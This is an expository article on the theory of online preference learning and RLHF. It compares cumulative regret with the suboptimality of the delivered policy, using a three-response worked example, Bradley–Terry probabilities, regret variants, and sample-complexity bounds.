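# Cumulative regret and final-policy suboptimality in online learning from human preferences

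## How a policy is learned from comparisons, round by round

Online learning from human preferences is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm, the learner, repeatedly produces two outputs, asks a person which is better, and adjusts its behaviour based on the answers. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that fits a large language model to people's preferences. Researchers have also used it in robotics. The learner adjusts a policy, written π, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response or action, given a prompt or state.

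Theorists judge such a learner by either its cumulative regret or its suboptimality. Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls of the policies the learner used during training, while suboptimality is the shortfall of the single policy it outputs at the end. A learner can do well on one criterion and badly on the other, since it may use poor policies to gather excellent data for finding a good final policy, or do well on average and stop on a bad policy. Theorists use the same protocol and the same statistical model of human choice for both criteria.

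### The protocol

Training runs for T rounds. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) analyses a version in which the learner begins round t by picking two policies, π_t and π′_t. It runs each policy once and obtains a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's movements during one attempt at a task. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares the two trajectories and returns a binary label y_t, which is 1 if the first is preferable and 0 otherwise. The learner stores the comparison, updates its policies and starts the next round.

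For a language model, the trajectory usually has a single step. The state is a prompt x from some fixed distribution, and the action is a whole response. Theorists call this setting a contextual bandit. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources because political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. A learner receives only that preference, without a score for either answer or the annotator's reason. This format is popular because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade them or write an ideal one.

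An online learner collects labels during training, using policies that depend on the labels it already has. In practice it collects them in batches. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) study a learner that gathers m labels per round before updating. They note that the developers of Claude and LLaMA 2 repeated this cycle about once a week. The LLaMA 2 team also started with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the data throughout.

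Algorithms differ mainly in where the second response comes from. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues pair each new policy with the one from the previous round. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws the second response from a fixed reference policy, typically the model before preference training. An algorithm in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) draws both responses from the current policy. Xiong and colleagues use a "main agent" that plays the best policy known so far and an "enhancer" that supplies a second response to make the comparison informative, regardless of that response's quality.

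The policy π_t that the learner holds in round t is called an iterate, and π_T is the last iterate. After round T, the learner returns an output policy π̂, which may differ from every iterate because the learner can compute a new policy from all the data.

### From hidden rewards to labels

The usual theory assumes that every response a to a prompt x has a reward r(x, a), a number that measures its quality and nobody observes directly. The value of a policy, J(π), is the average reward of its responses over the distribution of prompts. For trajectories, the value is the average discounted sum of rewards, where a reward h steps ahead has weight γ^h for some γ below 1. The gap of a policy is how far its value falls below that of the best policy.

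The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to labels. It assumes that response a beats response b with probability

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function.

Equal rewards give a coin toss, and a growing difference pushes the probability towards 1.

The running example has one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0. A beats B with probability σ(0.1), about 0.525, and beats C with probability σ(1.0), about 0.731. B beats C with probability about 0.711. The best policy always answers A. A policy that always answers B has a gap of 0.1, and one that always answers C has a gap of 1.

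With these numbers, ruling out C takes far fewer comparisons than ruling out B. On average, A's win rate is two standard errors above one half after fewer than twenty comparisons with C, but only after about 1,600 comparisons with B.

The Bradley–Terry model implies what Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A beats C more reliably than A beats B or B beats C. Real annotators may violate this property, and theorists who want to allow for that have to give up the scalar reward.

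Because the label probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, comparisons can't fully determine the rewards. Adding any constant c(x) to the rewards of all responses to prompt x leaves the differences unchanged. For example, rewards of 101, 100.9 and 100 for A, B and C give the same label probabilities as 1.0, 0.9 and 0. Chen and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ by such a prompt-dependent shift have the same likelihood on every dataset, although the value of the optimal policy changes by the average of c(x). Comparison data therefore can't determine a policy's absolute value, but they can still be used to estimate the gap between two policies' values, since the shift changes both by the same amount. Regret and suboptimality both consist of such gaps, so the missing constant doesn't affect them.

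### Estimating the reward

To carry over what it learns from one pair of responses to another, the learner needs a form for the reward. Most of the theory assumes a linear one,

r(x, a) = θ*ᵀφ(x, a),

where the feature map φ turns a prompt and a response into a vector of d numbers and θ* is an unknown vector of weights. In a language model, φ can be the network's final hidden state. Liu and colleagues list 768 coordinates for the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. For a trajectory, φ is the discounted sum of the features along the way. The assumption simplifies practice, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, acknowledge: they hold φ fixed, whereas the reward-learning step of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF-trained model, can change φ as well.

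With a linear reward, the probability that a beats b becomes σ(θ*ᵀz), where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) is the feature difference. Any feature with the same value in both responses cancels. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparing them any number of times gives no information about the first weight. In the running example, the simplest feature map has one coordinate per response, which makes θ* equal to (1.0, 0.9, 0). The coordinates of every feature difference then sum to zero, so comparisons give no information about θ* along the direction (1, 1, 1). Moving θ* in that direction adds the same amount to every reward, which is why it corresponds to the undetermined constant. Zhu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero, which here selects roughly (0.367, 0.267, −0.633).

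The learner estimates θ* by maximum likelihood: it takes the weights under which the observed labels were most probable. Formally, θ̂_t minimises

−Σ [y_s log σ(θᵀz_s) + (1 − y_s) log σ(−θᵀz_s)]

over all earlier rounds s < t and over weight vectors θ of length at most B. This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. The problem is convex, so standard software solves it.

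How far to trust θ̂_t depends on which differences the learner has compared. The design matrix keeps that record:

V_t = λI + Σ z_s z_sᵀ, summed over s < t,

with a small constant λ > 0 that keeps the matrix invertible. For a new comparison with feature difference z, the quantity w_t(z) = √(zᵀV_t⁻¹z) measures how poorly the past data cover it. Suppose that the learner in the running example has compared A with B 100 times, has never tried C, and uses λ = 1. Then w_t is about 0.10 for the pair A and B, and about 1.23 for the pair A and C. Comparisons can also help indirectly. Had the learner compared A with C and B with C, it could have obtained the difference between A and B by subtraction.

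Schlaginhaufen and colleagues turn this record into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once, the true weights lie in the confidence ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t) ≤ b_t²,

whose squared radius b_t² is of order κ[log(1/δ) + d log(t/d)] + λ. The radius grows only logarithmically with t, while V_t grows steadily along every direction that the learner keeps measuring, so the ellipsoid shrinks along those directions and stays wide along the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error on any single comparison: the estimated reward difference θ̂_tᵀz is within b_t·w_t(z) of the true one. Most of the algorithms in this field use that product, or an approximation to it, to decide what to try next.

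The factor κ in the radius is the largest inverse slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the model allows. Each past comparison adds σ′(θᵀz_s) z_s z_sᵀ to the curvature of the negative log-likelihood. Since the slope σ′ is at least 1/κ, the total curvature is at least V_t/κ, apart from the λ term. A separate concentration result shows that the true weights fit the labels worse than the estimate θ̂_t by at most order log(1/δ) + d log(t/d). Because the loss has at least this much curvature, weights that fit nearly as well as θ̂_t must be close to it, and converting the bound on fit into a bound on distance introduces the factor κ.

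When one response is much better than the other, the label gives little information about how much better it is. A response that leads by 5 units of reward wins 99.3% of the time, and one that leads by 6 wins 99.8% of the time. The inverse slope at a difference u is 2 + e^u + e^(−u). If the model allows differences of at most 1, as in the running example, κ is about 5.1; at 5 it is about 150 and at 10 about 22,000. For trajectories, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give κ as order exp(2BLH), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors at each step and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. Even with B = L = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is several hundred million. Their radius grows with √κ, which improves on the bound of Zhu and colleagues, which grows with κ. Both are worst-case figures, and a learner that mostly compares responses of similar quality may do much better.

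### The KL-regularised objective

Reward alone is often the wrong target for a language model. Xiong and colleagues observe that the policy with the highest "safety reward" tends to avoid answering at all, and that a policy trained hard against an imperfect reward estimate learns to exploit the estimate's errors. Practitioners therefore penalise distance from a reference policy π₀, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. The KL-regularised objective is

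J_η(π) = E[r(x, a)] − (1/η) E[KL(π ‖ π₀)],

where the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. A larger η means weaker regularisation. Notation varies between authors: Chen and colleagues write β for the penalty weight 1/η, and Xiong and colleagues use the letter η itself for that weight.

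The objective has an explicit solution, an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

π*_η(a|x) = π₀(a|x) e^(η r(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For a single prompt, J_η(π) becomes (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π*_η). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, namely zero, exactly when π equals π*_η. The same line shows that a policy falls short of the regularised optimum by (1/η) KL(π ‖ π*_η). The undetermined constant again does no damage, because a shift c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

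In the running example, suppose the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. Under strong regularisation (η = 1), the optimal policy answers A with probability 0.44, B with 0.40 and C with 0.16. Under weak regularisation (η = 10), the probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003. As regularisation weakens, C nearly disappears long before A and B are clearly separated. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's probability for each response is within a factor of e^η of the reference policy's. The optimal policy therefore stays random, whereas without the penalty it can always give the best response. Under the regularised objective, a learner's gap is the amount by which its J_η falls below that of π*_η, so a policy that always answers A has a positive gap.

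### Two ways to judge a run

Suppose two learners train on the A, B, C prompt with the plain reward. The first makes many comparisons that involve C, learns the rewards well, and ends with a policy that always answers A. It shows its annotators many bad responses along the way, but its final gap is zero. The second answers B in nearly every round and ends with a policy that always answers B, so it shows its annotators almost nothing bad but has a final gap of 0.1. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore analyse both the responses a learner tries during training, measured by cumulative regret, and the suboptimality of the policy it delivers. They point out that cumulative regret gives no guarantee about the last iterate.

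## Cumulative regret: what it counts and when that cost matters

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define cumulative regret by averaging the gaps of the two policies compared in each round and adding up the results:

R(T) = Σ ½[(J* − J(π_t)) + (J* − J(π′_t))], summed over t = 1, …, T,

where J* is the value of the best policy. The formula uses each policy's average reward, so one lucky response doesn't change it. The learner can't calculate its own regret, because it knows neither the true rewards nor the best policy. Theorists prove upper bounds on R(T) instead.

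In the running example, A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. If one policy always answers A and the other always answers B, each round adds (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 to cumulative regret. Comparing A with C adds 0.5, and comparing B with C adds 0.55.

Comparing A with A costs nothing and also teaches nothing. The label is a fair coin toss whatever the rewards are, and the feature difference is zero, so the design matrix gains no information. Every comparison that does teach something involves two different responses, at least one of which is worse than A, so it costs at least 0.05. A learner that has correctly settled on A can stop paying. One that has settled on B by mistake, and compares B with B from then on, pays 0.1 per round forever and never sees evidence of its error. (Under a KL-regularised objective the optimal policy is itself random, so two draws from it can differ and still be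 informative.)

### Charging for one response or for both

The averaged definition comes from research on dueling bandits. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, defines the problem as choosing among a fixed set of options ("arms") using only noisy comparisons between pairs ("duels"). *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) distinguishes strong regret, which is zero for a duel only if both arms are the best one, from weak regret, which is zero if either arm is.

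Chen and Frazier mostly use a binary version, which assigns a regret of 1 to each round that fails the test and 0 to every other round. When regret is measured by rewards, strong regret averages the two gaps, as R(T) does, and weak regret uses the smaller gap. Some authors add the two gaps instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure but doesn't change how regret grows.

Xiong and colleagues define a third version, which counts only the main agent's regret and ignores the enhancer that supplies the second response. The table gives the regret for several comparisons in the running example, with the main agent's response first.

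| Comparison | Both policies, averaged | Main agent only | Weak regret | Chance that the first response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A with B | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.525 |
| A with C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 |
| B with A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.475 |
| B with B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.500 |
| B with C | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.711 |

Under some conditions, exploration adds nothing to main-agent or weak regret. A main agent that answers A can face C in every round without adding to either, while the averaged regret grows by 0.5 each time. Xiong and colleagues give this as the main advantage of their design. They still limit how far the enhancer may move from the main agent by requiring that the KL divergence between the two, multiplied by the penalty weight, not exceed a measure of the information that the comparison offers. With that limit, they prove a bound of the same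 order for both versions. In general, a bound on averaged regret also bounds the main agent's regret, up to a factor of two, because no gap is negative, but a bound on the main agent's regret doesn't bound averaged regret.

The choice between strong and weak regret also changes how fast regret has to grow. Chen and Frazier cite a proof by Yue and colleagues that, in the worst case, the strong regret of any algorithm grows at least in proportion to N log T, where N is the number of arms. The logarithm arises because settling on the wrong arm adds regret proportional to T, so a learner facing a longer run has to make that mistake less likely, which takes more comparisons with inferior arms. Under weak regret, those extra comparisons add no regret as long as the best arm is in the pair.

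Chen and Frazier's algorithm, Winner Stays, takes advantage of this. It scores each arm by its wins minus its losses and compares the two arms with the highest scores, breaking ties in favour of arms it has just used. The winner meets the next arm, and the loser waits until the others have had their turn. An arm that keeps winning builds up a lead, so a challenger needs more and more net wins to displace it. When the arms have a consistent ranking, the probability that a worse arm still holds the lead over a better challenger after ℓ full cycles is at most ((1 − p)/p)^ℓ, where p is the smallest win probability above one half. The expected weak regret therefore has an upper bound that doesn't depend on T.

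That ceiling is constant in T, but it can be very high when two arms are close. In the running example, p is about 0.525, and Chen and Frazier's formula allows roughly 117 million rounds in which A isn't one of the two responses. The algorithm may do far better than this upper bound.

*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) extends both versions to losses that can change from round to round, and compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. Weak regret can then be negative. For example, if one of two arms is perfect and the other useless, and they swap every round, a learner that always shows both incurs no loss, while either arm alone fails half the time.

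### Win probabilities instead of rewards

Regret can also measure lost win probability. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) compares six search-ranking functions by the probability that one beats another, minus one half. On this scale, B falls short of A by 0.025 and C by 0.231. When win probability is a logistic function of the difference in reward, it flattens out as the difference grows. Responses 5 and 10 units of reward below a given response therefore both fall short of it by almost 0.5, so a bad response and a disastrous one add nearly the same regret.

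In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) define regret using win probabilities against a fixed reference policy, such as a pretrained model or a controller already approved as safe. In each episode, the learner runs both its own policy and the reference policy, and people compare the two trajectories. The episode's regret is the best achievable win rate against the reference minus the learner's win rate. Only the learner's policy counts toward regret, which makes sense if the reference is already in use and acceptable.

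For a single prompt, the response with the highest reward also has the highest win probability, so the same policy is best on both scales. The best policy can differ between the scales when a policy's outcome is random. Suppose one robot controller always earns 1 unit more than the reference, and another earns 5 units more in 30% of attempts and the same as the reference in the rest. The second earns 1.5 units more than the reference on average, but it wins only 65% of comparisons with the reference, while the first wins 73%. A learner with low regret on one scale could therefore have high regret on the other.

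### Sublinear regret and the √T rate

A learner has sublinear regret if R(T)/T, its average regret per round, tends to zero as T grows. Suppose a learner's regret is exactly √T. Its total regret is 10 after 100 rounds, an average of 0.1 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, an average of 0.001. Halving the average takes four times as many rounds. The learner that always compares B with B has linear regret of 0.1 per round, so its total is also 10 after 100 rounds but 100,000 after a million.

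A rate describes how regret grows but omits the constant factor. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(κd³T log³(dT/δ)) for the version of their algorithm designed for low regret. In the running example, d is 3 and κ is about 5.1. With a failure probability δ of 0.05 and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound after a million rounds is about 890,000. No gap exceeds 1, so regret can be at most a million, and the bound rules out very little. It becomes informative only over longer runs, although the algorithm's actual regret may be much lower.

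Systematically wrong labels can also prevent sublinear regret. Shi and colleagues consider M sources of labels, such as annotators or automated judges, whose win probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over K episodes. Their algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and ω = 10, this is 50 + 10 = 60, ignoring constants. An algorithm that treats the same labels as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, or 1,000. If ω grows in proportion to K, no method can guarantee sublinear regret, even with more sources, because adding sources reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

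### When the people who compare are also users

Summing the gaps is natural when the person who supplies the label also has to use the responses. Search engines are the standard example. In an interleaving test, the engine mixes the results of two ranking algorithms into one page and records which algorithm's result the user clicks first. Chen and Frazier argue that strong regret fits this case, because a page that draws only on the better algorithm serves the user best. Every comparison with a worse algorithm shows some of its results to someone looking for information.

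They recommend weak regret for services that offer a choice, such as a food delivery app that lists restaurants. A customer whose favourite restaurant is on the list loses nothing if a worse one appears beside it. This assumes that people reliably pick what is best for them, which is harder to defend for a chatbot that shows two answers to a live question and asks which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who sees A and C picks C 27% of the time. If the lower reward reflects a real loss to the user, and the user relies on the answer they picked, the expected loss is about 0.27, between the weak regret of 0 and the averaged regret of 0.5. For A and B, the expected loss is about 0.047, almost as large as the averaged regret, because users can barely tell the two apart.

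Users also give feedback when they correct a model's work. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies writing and coding assistants whose users edit a response until it meets their needs. The cost of a response is the edit distance between the draft and the user's final version. An edit also implies that the user prefers the final version to the draft, so the same record can train a model in several ways: by imitating the edited text, treating it as the winner of a comparison, or predicting edit costs and minimising them.

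Misra and colleagues first train one policy with each of these methods, and another that combines the first two, on a log of past edits. During deployment, a bandit algorithm chooses which policy answers each request. It picks the policy with the lowest average edit cost so far, after subtracting an allowance that is larger for policies it has rarely tried. The goal is to keep total editing during deployment low. Even the best policy leaves something to edit, so regret counts only the part of the total cost, including a KL term, that the best policy would have avoided. Each time the algorithm tries a worse policy, somebody has to do more rewriting. In experiments with simulated users, the combined approach did better across a range of settings than policies trained on one kind of feedback.

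### When nobody relies on the responses

Much preference data comes from paid annotators who read responses only to label them, so a bad response does little harm and the main expense is paying for labels. Twenty comparisons of A with C and two hundred comparisons of A with B both add 10 to the averaged regret, but the second set costs ten times as much in wages. An algorithm designed for low regret may avoid C because it is bad, even when comparing with C would be the quickest way to learn. Xiong and colleagues say that they mainly care about finding a good model, and they include regret bounds as a further result.

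The scale of deployment strengthens the case for ignoring regret during annotation. According to Xiong and colleagues, the LLaMA 2 team collected about 1.4 million comparisons online. If every one had been as bad as comparing C with C, the total regret would have been 1.4 million. A delivered policy with a gap of 0.1 would cause the same loss after 14 million answers, which a popular chatbot could give in a short time. Even if an annotator's bad experience counts as much as a user's, it is worth accepting many poor responses in training to remove a small flaw from the final policy.

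The case for counting regret is strongest when training never ends. Misra and colleagues describe user edits as a source of data for never-ending fine-tuning. In such a service, every policy is in use while the learner collects feedback on it, so there is no later period when a better final policy could make up for the reward lost to exploration. Regret can also matter in a laboratory, since a robot that tries a bad policy may break and annotators may have to read disturbing text. But the reward revealed by people's preferences may be a poor measure of these harms, and a direct limit on dangerous behaviour would address them better than keeping cumulative regret low.

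The right view for a system therefore depends mostly on how many people rely on its responses during training compared with how many will rely on the final policy. A company that labels data privately for a month and then serves one model for a year has good reason to ignore R(T), but a search engine that tests ranking algorithms on its ordinary visitors does not.

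## Suboptimality: how the delivered policy is judged

Suboptimality is the gap of the policy that the learner hands over after training. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write it as

SubOpt(π̂) = J* − J(π̂),

where J* is again the value of the best policy. In the running example, a policy that answers A and B equally often has a suboptimality of 0.05. The responses that annotators saw during training matter only through what the learner found out from them.

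Bandit theorists call the same quantity simple regret. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) prefer it to best-arm identification, another common goal, in which the learner succeeds only if it names the best response. They argue that when two responses have very close rewards, naming the better one has little meaning. Suppose B's reward were 0.999 instead of 0.9. A learner that compared A and B repeatedly and chose the majority winner would need about 11 million comparisons to be right 95% of the time, but choosing B by mistake would give a simple regret of only 0.001.

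### Close to optimal with high probability

Because labels are random, an unlucky run can lead any learner to a bad policy. Theorists therefore usually prove that SubOpt(π̂) is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is called an (ε, δ) guarantee, or a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. It has to hold for every reward function that the model allows, since the learner doesn't know which one is true.

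Suppose the learner has ruled out C and has to pick A or B. With ε = 0.05, it must pick A. If it picks the majority winner of repeated comparisons, it needs about 1,100 comparisons for δ = 0.05 and about 2,200 for δ = 0.01. With ε = 0.1, either response is acceptable, so the learner doesn't need to compare them.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses a Bayesian version of simple regret, which averages the gap over a prior distribution of possible rewards. A learner can have a small average gap and still have a large gap under rewards with low prior probability.

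Some authors use "PAC" for a limit on how many rounds the learner spends on policies with a gap above ε. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learner can meet this limit and still use a policy with a gap of ε/2 forever. According to *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017), many PAC algorithms deliberately stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy. With ε = 0.1, such an algorithm could settle on B and keep it regardless of how many more labels were available.

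### From a rate to a number of comparisons

Most upper bounds on suboptimality shrink in proportion to 1/√T. If SubOpt(π̂) is at most C/√T for some constant C, then C²/ε² comparisons are enough to bring it down to ε. This number is the sample complexity, and halving ε quadruples it.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' bound is of order κd³/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors. In the running example, with d = 3, κ of about 5.1 and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 14,000 comparisons. Including the logarithmic factor, which is the same as in their regret bound, raises the number to about 170 million, with δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant again set to 1. Such bounds are more useful for estimating how the need for labels grows than for deciding how many labels a project should buy.

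The 1/√T rate is the best possible in the worst case. Scheid and colleagues prove that when d is at least 16 and T is at least d², every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least about 0.0017·d/√T for some set of responses and some true weights of length at most 1. The upper bound for their method is about 30·d/√T, times a logarithmic factor. Apart from that factor, the two bounds differ only in their constants, by a factor of about 18,000.

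### What the learner can hand over

After T rounds the learner has T policies, a set of labelled comparisons and a series of reward estimates. It can build its output from any of these, and the choice can matter a great deal. In an invented run of 1,000 rounds on the A, B, C prompt, the learner's policy always answers B in the first 100 rounds, A in the next 899, and C in the last round, to learn more about C. B's estimated reward is 0.5 higher than A's in the first 100 rounds, and A's is 0.05 higher than B's from then on. C's is always well below both.

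| Output policy | Its answers after this run | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate, π_T | Always C | 1 |
| One iterate picked at random | Always A (89.9% chance), always B (10%) or always C (0.1%) | 0, 0.1 or 1; on average 0.011 |
| Mixture of all iterates | A, B or C, with a fresh draw for every user | 0.011 |
| Best iterate on held-out data | Always A, if the test is large enough | 0 |
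| Optimal policy for the final reward estimate | Always A | 0 |
| Optimal policy for the average of all estimates | Always B | 0.1 |

A different run could put these outputs in a different order. The random iterate and the mixture have the same average gap, which ties both to cumulative regret, but they spread the risk differently. A random iterate has a 0.1% chance of giving every user C, while the mixture is certain to give C to about one user in a thousand. The mixture also requires the developer to store every iterate or train one more policy to imitate them all, which takes a lot of storage or compute when each iterate is a large language model.

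Choosing the best iterate takes additional labeled comparisons that the learner didn't train on. When there are many candidates, the one with the highest test score is likely to have scored well partly by chance, so its score overstates its quality.

The last two outputs don't have to match any policy the learner used in training. Scheid and colleagues choose the best response under the final reward estimate. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) analyses a learner that averages all its estimates and chooses the best response under the average, although the version run on language models uses the final estimate. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also average the estimates.

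Averaging gives early, poor estimates as much weight as late ones. In the invented run, 100 estimates that favour B by 0.5 outweigh 900 that favour A by 0.05, so the average favours B by 0.005. Averaging helps in the proof, however. Since π̂ is optimal for the average estimate, its gap is at most the average error, over all rounds, in the estimated difference between the best policy and π̂. Each round's confidence ellipsoid limits that round's error, and adding up the limits gives the bound.

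### What "last iterate" means

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call their bound on SubOpt(π̂) a last-iterate guarantee, and use the same term for Das and colleagues' result. Despite the name, both bounds apply to the policy that is optimal for the average of all reward estimates, and give no guarantee for π_T. In the version of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm that has this guarantee, π_T is approximately optimal for a reward vector drawn at random around zero, and they acknowledge that the policies it uses in training can be highly suboptimal.

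Game theorists use the term more strictly. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) require a bound on the iterate in every round, without fixing T in advance. They explain that a bound for one chosen round is too weak because a learner can run any low-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then play the average of its past strategies in round T. That average is the last iterate, although the learner may never have played anything like it before.

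Liu, Wang and colleagues define a similarly strict criterion for bandits and reinforcement learning, the uniform last-iterate guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of π_t must stay below a bound F(δ, t) in all rounds at once, where F eventually shrinks as t grows. They prove that F can't shrink faster than 1/√t in general. At that rate, the gaps of the first T policies add up to order √T, so the criterion also implies low cumulative regret. The reverse doesn't hold, because low regret requires a good strategy only in most rounds (*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, 2026).

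A learner can meet the strict criterion by elimination, which means dropping a response for good once the data show that it is too far below the best. In the running example, the learner would never return to C after ruling it out. Liu, Wang and colleagues motivate the criterion with clinical trials, where patients should receive better treatments as evidence builds up, and a very bad treatment late in the trial is unacceptable even if it is rare. A service needs this guarantee if its newest policy always goes straight to its users, but a developer who trains in private and then computes a separate output policy does not.

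### Average and worst-prompt suboptimality

The value J(π) averages over prompts, so SubOpt(π̂) does too. Das and colleagues instead judge the output policy on the prompt where it does worst:

max over x of [max over a of r(x, a) − r(x, π̂(x))].

Scheid and colleagues define simple regret in the same way. The worst-prompt gap is never smaller than the average gap, and with N equally frequent prompts it is at most N times as large. A policy that loses 5 units of reward on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing on the rest has a worst-prompt gap of 5 and an average gap of 0.0005.

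The average gap is the natural measure of total benefit to users if the averaged prompts resemble those users will send. The worst-prompt gap doesn't depend on how often each prompt occurs, so it suits cases where a rare failure would be serious or where nobody knows what users will ask. It is also a harsh standard, since a single obscure prompt can determine its value.

This difference is easy to miss when comparing published rates. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues say their bound matches that of Das and colleagues except for an extra factor of √d, but they bound the average gap over starting states, whereas Das and colleagues bound the gap on every prompt.

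### A hard case for prompts chosen at random

According to Das and colleagues, most practical RLHF systems pick prompts for labelling uniformly at random from a pool. They prove that this can leave a large worst-prompt gap when the learner chooses any two responses to each of T sampled prompts, fits the reward by maximum likelihood and then always gives the response with the highest estimated reward.

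The pool has N prompts, each with the same two possible responses, a and a′. The features have two coordinates. On N − 1 "good" prompts, the feature difference between a and a′ is (1, 0). On the one "bad" prompt, it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weight vector is θ* = α(1/2, √3/2), which has length α. The reward of a is therefore α/2 higher than that of a′ on every prompt, since the difference on the bad prompt is −α/4 + 3α/4.

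Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1). This makes the probability that a wins any comparison equal to σ(log(N − 1)) = 1 − 1/N. The learner goes wrong if two things happen together:

- All T sampled prompts are good, which has probability (1 − 1/N)^T.
- Given that, a wins every comparison, which also has probability (1 − 1/N)^T.

Together they have probability (1 − 1/N)^(2T), which is at least 1 − 2T/N. In that case, the labels depend only on the first coordinate of the weights, and all of them favour a. The likelihood increases with the first weight, so the maximum-likelihood estimate among vectors of length at most α is θ̂ = (α, 0). This estimate ranks the responses correctly on all good prompts, but on the bad prompt it gives a reward difference of −α/2, so the learner answers a′ and loses α/2 = log(N − 1).

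With N = 10,000 and T = 500, the worst-prompt gap is about 9.2 with probability at least 0.9. In that event, the average gap is 9.2/10,000, or about 0.0009.

The theorem therefore counts against uniform sampling only if the policy is judged by its worst prompt. If users send prompts with the same frequencies as the pool, the learner's policy is already nearly optimal on average. Uniform sampling is unlikely to miss a common kind of prompt entirely. If 1% of the pool were bad, 500 draws would miss all of those prompts with probability below 0.7%. Das and colleagues' experiments compare reward accuracy and win rates over a whole set of test prompts, so the advantage they report for choosing prompts actively is in average quality, which the theorem doesn't address.

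The result also requires T to be far below N. At T = N/2, the lower bound of 1 − 2T/N on the probability of failure reaches zero. One comparison on the bad prompt is enough to correct the ranking there if a wins it, and a learner that draws 30,000 prompts from a pool of 10,000 will include the bad one about 95% of the time. But labelling budgets far below the size of the pool are realistic, because labels cost much more to collect than prompts.

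The other condition, that the reward scale α grows with N, is less realistic because at N = 10,000 it has annotators choosing the better response 99.99% of the time. Das and colleagues need this near-unanimity to determine exactly which estimate the learner will reach, but a weaker version of the problem remains at a fixed scale. Suppose the true weights are either (1, √3) or (1, −√3). On good prompts, a leads by 1 in both cases, so labels there don't help distinguish the cases. On the bad prompt, a leads by 1 in one case and trails by 2 in the other. With N = 10,000 and T = 500, uniform sampling misses the bad prompt 95% of the time, and the learner then has to guess. In at least one of the two cases, any learner therefore picks the wrong response on that prompt with probability at least 47%, however it fits its estimate.

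Scheid and colleagues prove a related result with weights of length at most 1. If the learner can't choose its prompts, there is a sequence of prompts and responses that leaves any algorithm with a worst-prompt gap above a fixed constant, however large T is. They chose this sequence to be unhelpful, whereas Das and colleagues use random draws.

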